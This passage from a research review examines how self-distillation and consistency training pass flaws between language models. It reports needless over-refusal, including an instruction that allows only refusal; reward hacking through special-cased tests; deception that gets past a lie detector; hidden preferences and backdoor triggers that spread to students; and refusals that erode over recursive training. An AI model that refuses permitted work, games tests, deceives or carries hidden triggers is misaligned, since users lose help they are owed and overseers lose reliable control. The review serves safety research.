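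Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing set of preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. They kept the pairs for which a system prompt most favoured the preferred response over the rejected one. When the system prompt was an instruction to respond in Spanish, a student trained on the selected pairs responded in Spanish, although the pairs contained no Spanish. So a student can pick up a trait from the choice of answers, even if the teacher wrote none of them.

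These effects also transferred between model families, so the models don't always need a shared starting point. Some correlations between text and traits may be common to many models. Feng and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions and a judge model removes every answer that hints at it. The preference still reached students from other families, but people and judge models could often find subtle traces of it in the remaining answers. Whether a flaw counts as hidden therefore depends on how closely someone looks. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for the system prompt that best accounts for a whole dataset. This search detected sycophancy and misalignment in data selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method.

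### Failed replications

Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and none in Qwen when they trained all its weights. It appeared when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how many independent directions it can use. Subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks, and the researchers concluded that it was a side effect of LoRA.

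Feng and colleagues traced that pattern to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully trained student. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also picked up the preference strongly. Their explanation is that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists, whereas one with fewer adjustable weights or more examples has to learn what the lists have in common. They always chose the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a developer should expect.

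Developers often limit how far fine-tuning can change a model to protect its other behaviour. But in these experiments, penalising larger changes made the hidden preference transfer more strongly.

Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9 percent when tested with no system prompt. A tester who changes the system prompt could therefore miss most of the effect. So could one who asks only direct questions, since many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but brought up the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

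### What self-distillation could pass on

Self-distillation meets the shared-start condition by design. But if the teacher and student have the same weights, the student already has every flaw stored in them, so training can only add what the teacher's context contributes.

In context distillation, the student learns the whole effect of the added instruction, including side effects that the developer never listed. A safety instruction might make the teacher slightly more suspicious of users, and its answers about recipes might then faintly show that suspicion. In BCT, the teacher's prompt leaves out the hint or disguise that the student sees, so the student mainly learns how the model behaves without it, which is what the developer wants. The risk grows if the teacher's weights differ from the student's, for example because the teacher had extra training, or if small transfers accumulate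 over many rounds.

These are inferences from experiments with other set-ups. Feng and colleagues list on-policy self-distillation among the cases where nobody yet knows whether their results hold.

### Reward hacking learned from correct answers

The clearest evidence that a teacher's context can do harm comes from an experiment in which every training answer was correct. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with several tests, one of them wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test required it to return 20 when given 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

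They built the training data as follows:

1. Tell the model to pass the tests even if it must special-case its solution. It then hacked 28 percent of the time.
2. Sample ten solutions to each problem and select one that isn't a hack.
3. Remove any remaining hacks with a judge model and by hand, which left 146 examples.
4. Fine-tune the model on these solutions, with their reasoning, but without the instruction to pass the tests.

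The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same solutions with the instruction kept in the prompts made the model hack less.

The reasoning explains at least part of this. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. In the example above, the model considered writing a special case for the wrong test, then wrote the correct program. Training on such a text makes the model more likely to write the correct program, but also more likely to consider the hack.

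Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model considers hacking on 10 percent of problems and hacks on half of those, so its hacking rate is 5 percent. After training, it considers hacking on 30 percent of problems and hacks on 30 percent of those, so its rate rises to 9 percent, even though it was trained only to write honest programs. Suppose another model starts out considering hacking on 80 percent of problems and hacks on half of those. If training leaves it with the same habits as the first, its rate falls from 40 to 9 percent.

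The results for other models fit this. Training on the same data made GPT-4o hack more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. All of them still hacked more than they did after training with the instruction left in the prompt. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't purely subliminal, since it also appeared in models that hadn't written the data. Subliminal learning may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

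They didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would show how much the reasoning matters. They also tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the mechanism explains why leading models hack today. But the experiment does undermine the natural safeguard of filtering self-generated data by final answer, as Irpan and colleagues did with refusals, because that filter controls the student's conclusions but not its reasoning.

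### What decides the direction

The same technique can reduce hacking if the developer reverses the two prompts. Let $s$ be the instruction present when the model writes its answers, and $s'$ the one present during training. For answers sampled without a filter,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|s,x)}\big[\log\pi(y|s,x)-\log\pi(y|s',x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s',x)\big)\ge0.$$

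On average, then, the answers are more typical of $s$ than of $s'$. Training makes them more likely under $s'$, so the model comes to behave under $s'$ more as it does under $s$. Its tendency to hack grows if $s$ encourages hacking more than $s'$ does, and shrinks if $s$ encourages it less. A filter can offset this, but only for the features it checks.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) describes *recontextualization*, which reduces misbehaviour by changing the prompt between generation and training. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that allows or requests it. The method is meant for cases where the reward is faulty. In one experiment, a lie detector caught only 70 percent of lies, and the reward favoured an undetected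 lie over the truth. Recontextualized models were less deceptive than models with ordinary training, and did better on a corrected reward that gave no credit for lies.

The contrast between the prompts was essential. In an experiment that rewarded models for exploiting a crude grading rule, using the same prompt throughout made exploitation more common, even when that prompt discouraged it. The ICML version of *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* also reports that the method prevented models from becoming sycophantic.

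The method has a drawback if the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2 to 4.4 percent of answers, while recontextualized training cut it to 6.0 percent, though the difference is small enough to be noise. Recontextualization also weakened instruction-following somewhat, which is unsurprising because it trains a model to answer honestly when the prompt says "lie to the user".

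When BCT is used against jailbreaks, the contrast between its plain and disguised prompts helps in the same way. But a pair of prompts can differ in several ways. Llama 2's safety instruction probably made the teacher both safer and overcautious, and context distillation passed both traits on to the student.

### Flaws that appear only with certain prompts

Developers sometimes create a conditional flaw on purpose. When training on data that contains an unwanted trait, they can use *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction asking for the trait to every training prompt, so that the model learns to show the trait when the instruction is there and behave normally otherwise. Anyone who restores the instruction, or writes something close to it, can then bring the trait back.

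The experiment cited earlier as a case where BCT works well comes from Gautam and Shah's *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*. They inoculated three models while training them on harmful advice about extreme sports, investments or medicine. They then ran BCT with about 200 of each model's answers to prompts without the inoculation instruction.

For the sports models, the share of misaligned answers under the instruction fell from between 28.9 and 40.4 percent to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary question-and-answer pairs reduced it only partly, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result. The improvement extended to rewordings and indirect versions of the sports instruction that the models hadn't seen in training, with at most 3 percent of answers misaligned.

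The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still produced the most misaligned answers, between 11 and 17 percent of the time. But before any of this training, the models gave misaligned answers to that prompt 60.1 percent of the time on average. Most or all of the remaining misalignment could therefore come from ordinary obedience to a system prompt rather than from the harmful advice.

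The comparison also suggests a possible drawback. If the models now follow a malicious instruction less than they originally did, they may have learned to pay less attention to instructions in general. A reader of the post raised this concern, and the response was that the models might indeed ignore instructions about giving harmful advice. One could test for a general effect by giving each model harmless instructions, such as to answer in two sentences, and comparing how often it complies before and after BCT.

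This success depended on knowing the trigger. Take the model that answers in French when a prompt contains a female name, and suppose its developer uses BCT against jailbreaks without knowing about the backdoor:

- If the plain requests contain no names but some disguises add a female character, the student learns to answer those in English. The training weakens the backdoor by luck.
- If neither version contains a female name, all the recorded answers are in English and the backdoor probably survives.
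- If the plain requests contain female names and the disguises remove them, the French answers spread to prompts that lacked the trigger.

Someone reading the recorded answers could notice the problem only in the last case. A flaw tied to one trigger is an extreme example of what Africa and Mani call brittle, but how easily it disappears depends on whether the trigger appears in the training prompts.

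### Refusals from an outside teacher

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) seems to show that even learning to refuse can make a model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three smaller models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses. The last column is for models trained only on the responses that a judge model classed as simple refusals.

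| Student | Before | All responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama's rise after training on all the responses is not statistically significant, but the other two rises are. The teacher gave unsafe responses to only 3.1 percent of the test prompts.

Zhang and colleagues think much of the harm came from "boundary" responses, which stay safe while discussing a dangerous subject in detail, such as a careful reply to an unsafe role-play. The judge classified 33.1 percent of o1-mini's responses as boundary responses and 57.2 percent as simple refusals. A student might learn from boundary responses to engage with dangerous requests without learning where to stop. As in the hacking experiment, it would pick up an approach from acceptable answers and go wrong when applying it elsewhere.

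The evidence for this is weaker than the last column suggests. Zhang and colleagues used o1-mini's responses without filtering them, and if its error rate was the same on the training prompts, nearly 900 of those responses were unsafe. Keeping only simple refusals would have removed these too. Part of the rise in Qwen's unsafe answers may also reflect better language skills. Before training, 87 percent of its answers in Swahili were irrelevant or not proper sentences, and as that share fell, the share of unsafe answers rose.

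Training on an outside teacher's answers is also a poor guide to the effects of self-teaching. Since o1-mini and the students start from different weights, subliminal learning should play a smaller part than it could in self-distillation. But training on text from an unfamiliar model probably changes the student's weights more, which can damage other abilities. All three students lost about 5 to 8 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, and they lost similar amounts after training on simple refusals alone. BCT barely affected general knowledge in Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, though it badly damaged gpt-oss-20b.

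The study shows that students can become less safe after training on responses that are mostly safe. To test whether self-distillation carries the same risk, researchers could have each student answer the 28,000 prompts, remove the unsafe answers, and train it on an equal number of its own and o1-mini's responses to the same prompts.

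## What happens when the student becomes the next teacher

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher kept the same weights throughout training. A developer can also let the student become the next teacher and repeat the process, which is called *recursive self-distillation*. Each new teacher then benefits from whatever the student before it learned, but any checks the developer made on the first teacher don't cover later ones.

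Suppose a model complies with some kind of harmful request 2 percent of the time. The teacher sees an extra phrase, or cue, that raises the log-odds of complying by 0.5, and the student trains without the cue until it complies as often as the teacher. If $p_n$ is the student's rate after $n$ rounds, then

$$\operatorname{logit}p_n=\operatorname{logit}p_0+0.5\ \text{with a frozen teacher, and}\quad \operatorname{logit}p_n=\operatorname{logit}p_0+0.5\,n\ \text{with a replaced one.}$$

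| Rounds | Teacher frozen | Teacher replaced each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 13% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 53% |
| 12 | 3.3% | 89% |

If the teacher is frozen, the student reaches its target in the first round and stays there, whereas replacing the teacher with the student moves the target every time the student reaches it.

The example assumes that the student matches its teacher exactly, that no other training pulls compliance back down, and that the cue affects every new teacher equally. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the cue's effect halved each round, the total shift in log-odds would never exceed 1, and compliance would level off at about 5 percent. If the cue lowered the log-odds by 0.5 each round instead of raising them, compliance would almost disappear after eight rounds.

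A developer who watched only the training loss could easily miss the drift. In the example with replacement, the KL divergence between one round's model and the next never exceeds about 0.03, but between the eighth student and the original model it is 1.38.

### Progressive misalignment

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that real models can drift in this way, which they call *progressive misalignment*. They trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on 20 harmful prompts about subjects such as weapons, theft and hacking. Both models handled all 20 safely at the start. Qwen gave nearly all of them a stock refusal, while Phi-4 often changed the subject to something harmless, such as how to secure one's own accounts. Each model trained on one prompt and one answer at a time, and the updated model became the next teacher after every step.

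The cue was "Excellent", "I like Owls" or, as a control, "Do not help with my request". In off-policy training, the teacher read the cue before writing its answer. In on-policy training, the teacher read the student's answer and then the cue, as if a user had just replied "Excellent", before scoring the answer.

Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen and from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4. "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to 89 percent. On-policy training had a smaller effect. The two models reached 47 to 57 percent after "Excellent", and Qwen reached 73 percent after "I like Owls". StrongREJECT scores also rose. None of the test questions were among the 20 training prompts, so the models had become more compliant in general.

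In the most informative comparison, the original model remained the teacher throughout off-policy training with "Excellent", and compliance did not rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance. So the answers were not harmful to train on by themselves, and the rise seems to require replacing the teacher. But the frozen teacher also kept supplying the same 20 answers, whereas the replacement teachers wrote new ones. Having a frozen teacher write new answers on every pass would separate the effects of these two differences.

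The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with messages from a simulated user, played by Qwen3 8B. They told it to be either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person, to accept refusals and never to ask for more. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose, to as much as 64 percent off-policy and 55 percent on-policy. In the on-policy version, the simulated user had to praise whatever it received, including the early refusals and any harmful answers, so its praise gave the model no reason to return to refusing. In the off-policy version, the user stated a preference before the answer, such as for clear and useful explanations. That may have encouraged the model slightly towards answering, even though the user also welcomed refusals.

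Larger models were more susceptible. Across six Qwen3 models, off-policy training with "Excellent" lowered compliance in the smallest (0.6B parameters) and raised it by 64 percentage points in the largest (32B). Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to their context, so the same cue creates a larger gap between teacher and student. Smaller models also started with higher compliance, which left less room for an increase. The 14B model's compliance rose by 66 points in the main experiment, so the effect may stop growing at about that size, or the models may be close to the maximum.

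Mixing in harmless prompts gave little protection. The table shows SORRY-Bench compliance after training with "Excellent" on different mixtures, with one trained model behind each figure:

| Harmful prompts out of 20 | Qwen, off-policy | Qwen, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1% | 31.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 15 | 88.3% | 48.6% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
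| 10 | 83.6% | 48.1% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 14.0% | 89.6% | 74.9% |

On-policy training on these mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts made Phi-4 more compliant than training on harmful prompts alone, though some training settings differed. The teacher received the cue with the harmless prompts too and changed after every update, so those prompts were not a benign anchor in the usual sense. Training on selected harmless prompts also made both models more compliant, so harmful prompts aren't necessary for the effect.

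The models did about as well as before on school mathematics and following formatting instructions, so tests of general ability would not have shown the change, just as MMLU did not show over-refusal.

### How a neutral cue could have this effect

The log-odds example needs a correction to fit these results. Adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original models' prompts left compliance about the same or lowered it. If each round had repeated the cue's initial effect, the models would have stayed as safe as they were or become safer. The effect must therefore have changed as the weights changed, or the cue must have altered something that affected compliance only later.

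Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the model loses its refusals through changes to the first few words of its answers. They compared the original and trained models' probabilities at each position in answers to SORRY-Bench. The KL divergence grew over training, mostly at the first few tokens. Earlier research had found that safety training also acts mainly on these tokens. A model that begins with "I'm sorry" will almost certainly refuse, but it may not if it begins differently. A cue could make cheerful openings slightly more likely without causing any harmful answers at first. Over many rounds, "I'm sorry" would become so rare that the model stopped refusing.

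This would explain why the control cue did no harm. "Do not help with my request" makes the refusal openings even more likely, so repeating its effect should preserve refusals. Compliance did fall or stay about the same.

However, the divergence would probably look similar whatever caused the models to stop refusing, because refusals and compliant answers differ most obviously at the beginning. One could test the explanation by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss and seeing whether compliance still rises. Measuring the cue's effect on compliance after every round would show when the effect changes direction. A run without the cue would show how much of the drift comes from training repeatedly on single random answers.

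The size of the effect also depends on when training stops. If training runs too long, the models degenerate and may just repeat the cue. The researchers excluded models that gave more than 5 percent nonsensical answers. From the rest, they chose the pass through the data with the highest combined compliance on validation questions from the two benchmarks. The reported figures are therefore close to the worst a developer would find among fluent models, rather than what a typical stopping point would give. This choice can't account for a rise from 31 to 97 percent. It also makes the control more convincing, because even its most compliant version was no less safe than the original.

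Both model families are open-weight, and the largest model has 32 billion parameters. Replacing the teacher after every example is also an extreme schedule, so the results don't show how fast a model would drift if its developer replaced the teacher once a month.

### Is this entrenchment?

Africa and Mani gave their models a flaw before consistency training began. Here the first teacher answered every training prompt safely, so there was apparently no mistake to entrench.

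One safe answer to each prompt doesn't show that a model would always answer safely. If it complied with each of the 20 prompts 2 percent of the time, it would still give 20 safe first answers about two-thirds of the time. Qwen also complied with 31 percent of SORRY-Bench requests before training, so recursive self-distillation may have amplified a tendency it already had. Compliance is a new error on requests that the original model would almost never have fulfilled.

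The answer also depends on which teacher we compare the student with. Each student may copy its own teacher almost perfectly, and so inherit nearly all of its errors, but after a hundred rounds of copying, the last student can behave very differently from the first teacher. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' models may have accumulated needless refusals across rounds in the same way.

A safety benchmark easily detects the errors, and a developer who kept the original weights can compare the two models or restore the original. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test how much training it would take to restore the refusals. Within the training loop, though, the drift is hard to reverse because the loop no longer contains a model that still refuses and could act as teacher.

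### How often to replace the teacher

A developer could avoid this drift by never replacing the teacher, but the student may then learn less. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this problem for mathematical reasoning. A frozen teacher soon becomes outdated because it doesn't change as the student improves, but if the teacher changes as fast as the student, it takes on the student's errors and can no longer correct them.

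Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, tested several schedules on Qwen3-8B with multiple-choice chemistry questions. Where possible, the teacher saw a correct answer from another of the student's attempts. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions:

| Teacher's weights | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the student every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0.0% |
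| Moving average of the student's weights | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Frozen at the start | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Copied only when the student has improved | – | 80.6% |

When the teacher was replaced with a copy of the student at every step, the answers grew uncontrollably long within ten steps, and the researchers had to stop the run. Copying every 50 steps worked best at first, but the student happened to be unstable when it was copied at step 150. By step 189, the model was producing repetitive text and getting everything wrong. Later copies passed on the damaged weights, and the model never recovered. The 50-step schedule failed in all three runs on chemistry and all three on biology.

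The moving average replaces the teacher gradually. At each step it sets the teacher's weights to

$$\theta_T\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\theta_T+\alpha\,\theta_S,$$

where $\theta_S$ are the student's weights and $\alpha$ was 0.04 in this comparison. This prevents one bad copy from ruining the teacher, but it doesn't stop a steady drift. If the student in the log-odds example always stayed 0.5 ahead of its teacher, the teacher would move by roughly 0.02 per step and take 25 steps to drift as far as one full replacement.

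Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a moving-average teacher is better than a frozen one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) and *It Takes Two* (2026), a paper on sharing private information appropriately, both favour the moving average. In both, training was unstable when the current student was its own teacher. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports better mathematics results with a frozen teacher. In its experiments, the teacher saw extra information about the solution and expressed less doubt than the student. Training made the student more confident, and a teacher that followed the student became more confident still. A moving teacher seems most likely to do harm when its extra context consistently pushes in a direction the developer doesn't want.

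Guo and colleagues got their best result by replacing the teacher with a copy of the student only when the student's average score had risen and its answers were not growing unusually long. Without the score condition, training collapsed at step 218. This safeguard needs an answer key, which self-distillation often lacks. It also measures the wrong thing for detecting progressive misalignment, because the models that became misaligned could still do mathematics. A developer worried about refusals would have to test them before each replacement.

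### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) had already described a broader form of this loop, in which each new model learns from its predecessor's text. In what the researchers call *model collapse*, the models first lose rare kinds of output, and later ones produce a narrow range that barely resembles the original data.

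Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, dropped from 115 to 34. They then fine-tuned further generations of the model, each on text generated by the one before, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every generation, performance worsened only slightly.

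Sampling alone can cause collapse. If an answer has probability $q$, it will be missing from a sample of $M$ answers with probability $(1-q)^M$. An answer that a model gives 1 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from 100 samples. A successor that learned only from those samples would never give that answer, and neither would later generations.

This kind of drift has no consistent direction. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each generation copies its sample exactly, only one answer eventually remains, and each answer's chance of being that one equals its original probability. If a model initially complied 2 percent of the time, about 98 in 100 such loops would end in permanent refusal and two in permanent compliance. Sampling noise alone would not explain the progressive misalignment experiments, where compliance rose consistently and the control cue prevented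 the rise.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that earlier studies had mostly thrown away the old data at each generation. They trained small language models on children's stories, then trained each new model either on the latest model's output alone or on that output plus all the earlier data. The models got worse with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed as good or improved when it accumulated. For linear regression, Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that argument to prove that the error stays bounded when data accumulates. Image models still slowly got worse with accumulated data and stopped producing details such as glasses.

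Later work disagreed about how much real data is enough. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) replies that a lasting share of real data can be sufficient without being necessary. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, found the exact condition for one simple case, estimating a normal distribution from accumulated data. Let $r_t$ be the real share of the new data in round $t$, $n_t$ the amount of new data and $N_{t+1}$ the total afterwards. The estimate converges to the truth if and only if

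$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty.$$

With rounds of equal size, $n_t/N_{t+1}$ shrinks roughly like $1/t$. Any fixed share of real data, even 1 percent, is then enough for the estimate to converge to the truth, but a share that shrinks like $1/t$ is not. Convergence is very slow when most of the new data is synthetic. If no new real data arrives, the estimate never reaches the truth, but the expected squared error of its mean never exceeds twice that of the first estimate. This fits the bounded error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found.

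The pessimistic and optimistic results partly concern different kinds of error. *Strong Model Collapse* treats synthetic data as coming from a source that differs from the real one. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the synthetic data has only sampling errors, so it improves as the estimate does. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that also keeps all its data, but adds only the generated examples closest to some preferred target. This selection pushes the estimate in the same direction every round. Because the original data makes up an ever smaller part of the total, the estimate moves all the way to that target and its variety falls to zero.

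A cue that always pushes the same way is more like this biased selection than like sampling noise. So for recursive self-distillation, keeping the original answers probably isn't enough unless they remain a large part of each round's training. Suppose that in the log-odds example, a fixed share of the training answers comes from the original model without the cue, and the rest come from the latest teacher. If that share is 10 percent, compliance still climbs to about 75 percent, but if it is 50 percent, compliance stops at about 5 percent. The cue in this example multiplies a small compliance rate by about 1.6 each round, so the original answers have to make up around 40 percent of the training answers to keep compliance low.

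A frozen teacher eliminates the drift. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) study networks of models that learn from one another, and count a model that never updates as a stable source, like real data. They prove that a model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back to such a source. But a frozen teacher also makes the same mistakes every time, and its student still inherits them.

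## Testing the teacher and limiting what the student copies

Before training a student, a developer should measure how often the teacher is wrong in the source context, since the student copies what the teacher does there. The developer should measure this separately for harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and factual questions. Suppose a teacher responds correctly to 99 percent of harmful requests, 85 percent of look-alikes and 80 percent of factual questions. A student would become very safe but inherit needless refusals and many wrong answers, and the developer couldn't tell this from the 88 percent average alone.

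Each result needs its own labels: a list of harmful requests, a list of requests that people have judged harmless, and an answer key.

### The teacher flip rate

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* tests the teacher on harmful requests. In its method, OPSA, a frozen teacher sees an added safety instruction and the student learns to behave the same way without it. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and chose the one with the highest teacher flip rate. For an instruction $c$ and a set $H$ of harmful requests, this is

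$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\big[T(x)\text{ is unsafe and }T(c,x)\text{ is safe}\big],$$

where $T(x)$ is the teacher's answer without the instruction and $T(c,x)$ its answer with it. The rate can't exceed the share of requests that the model answered unsafely to begin with, so a model that was already safe gets a low rate however good its teacher is.

The flip rate did predict how safe the students became. The researchers trained three small models with each of three instructions. The table compares the instructions with the lowest and highest flip rates, using averages over training sets with different numbers of harmless prompts:

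| Model | Flip rate | Harmful requests answered after training | Harmless requests refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 77.5% | 5.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.0% | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.3% | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9.0% | 75.8% | 4.1% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 54.3% | 34.7% | 16.5% |

The last column shows that over-refusal rose with the flip rate, contrary to a figure caption in the paper. The size of the increase is uncertain because refusals varied widely between training sets.

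The students probably learned to refuse harmful prompts and then began refusing harmless ones too, as happened in the experiments with BCT. They probably didn't copy these refusals from the teacher, because on harmless prompts OPSA gives the teacher a different instruction, which states that the request is safe and forbids refusing it.

The flip rate takes no account of needless refusals, so it can favour very harsh instructions. The winning one includes the line "Your only allowed action is to refuse." A matching rate for harmless requests would expose this. The measure below is a suggestion made here and is not part of OPSA. For a set $B$ of harmless look-alikes, the *benign flip rate* is

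$$\mathrm{BFR}(c)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[T(x)\text{ answers and }T(c,x)\text{ refuses}\big].$$

Suppose a developer tries two instructions on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that resemble them. The first makes 140 harmful answers safe and turns 10 harmless answers into refusals. The second, which is harsher, makes 160 harmful answers safe but turns 190 harmless answers into refusals. The harsher instruction has a higher teacher flip rate, 80 percent compared with 70 percent, but its benign flip rate is 95 percent, compared with 5 percent for the first.

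The benign flip rate leaves out harmless prompts that the teacher refuses even without the instruction, so the developer should also report the teacher's total refusal rate on harmless prompts. If the teacher gets a separate instruction for harmless prompts, as in OPSA, the developer should use that instruction when testing the teacher on them. The benign flip rate of the refusal instruction then matters only for harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful.

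### Testing the teacher on the student's text

In on-policy training, the teacher scores text the student wrote, so it isn't enough for the teacher to give good answers of its own. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested Qwen3 teachers that saw the worked solution to each mathematics problem. On problems the 8B model had failed 12 times in a row, seeing the solution raised the teacher's accuracy from 0 to 58.6 percent.

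They then showed teachers of three sizes the beginnings of student answers and asked whether the work was correct so far. Even when given the solution, the teachers caught only 13.0 to 25.5 percent of the beginnings that contained an error. A teacher can evidently use a solution to reach the right answer without detecting the student's error.

The student is trained on the teacher's token probabilities rather than its verdicts, but those probabilities gave weak guidance too. When Qiu and Agarwal let the teacher choose between possible continuations, its choices led to reliably more correct answers than the student's only for the smallest model. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) also cites a study in which the teacher followed the reference solution more closely than it followed correctness. If so, a mistake in the reference would probably reach the student.

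*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests refusals in a similar way with the *teacher rescue rate*. The student begins an answer to a harmful request, the teacher continues it with a refusal instruction in its prompt, and a judge decides whether the complete answer is safe. Early in training, the teacher rescues fewer answers as the student's part gets longer. EOPSA therefore limits the student's training answers to the longest of three lengths (128, 256 or 1,024 tokens) at which the teacher rescues at least 75 percent. Like the flip rate, this test uses only harmful requests, so a teacher that refuses everything scores well.

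### Training on chosen tokens

EOPSA also restricts which tokens the student learns from. A refusal instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions, so many of the differences between teacher and student have nothing to do with safety. At each position, the program compares the most probable token of each. It keeps the position if the pair fits one of three patterns:

- The teacher turns towards refusal while the student carries on, as when the student's choice is "First" and the teacher's is "But".
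- The student is doing the task and the teacher is examining it, as with "start" and "consider".
- Either choice is a word about risk or refusal, such as "illegal".

A language model compiled the word lists before training. For Qwen3-1.7B, this left an average of 7.4 tokens per example, compared with 654 when the student trained on every token. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model handled safely and of harmless requests it refused:

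| Model | Safe: untrained | Safe: all tokens | Safe: EOPSA | Refused: untrained | Refused: all tokens | Refused: EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4 | 83.5 | 91.2 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 | 94.2 | 98.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.2 | 75.6 | 96.1 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 14.6 |

The choice of tokens matters. After training on about 2 percent of tokens with a fixed length, Qwen3-1.7B handled 80.4 percent of harmful requests safely when the positions were random, 85.3 percent when they were the ones where teacher and student differed most, and 90.0 percent with EOPSA's lists. So the size of a difference is a poor guide to its relevance. According to *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026), the teacher's uncertainty is also a poor guide to its errors, since a teacher may be uncertain only because several continuations are good.

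Selecting tokens can stop a student from copying its teacher's style, but it doesn't check whether the teacher should have refused. If the teacher mistakes a question about buying coke for one about the drug, EOPSA keeps the tokens "But" and "illegal". *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) retrains the teacher before the student copies it, so that safety does less damage to the model's expressiveness.

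### Students that are safer than their teachers

Liu and colleagues found that EOPSA students became safer than their teachers. The student's improvement over the untrained model was 137 percent of the teacher's for Qwen3-1.7B and 103 percent for Qwen3-4B. If these figures come from the same tests as the table, the 1.7B teacher handled about 81 percent of harmful requests safely and its student about 91 percent, while the 4B teacher and student differed by only about one percentage point.

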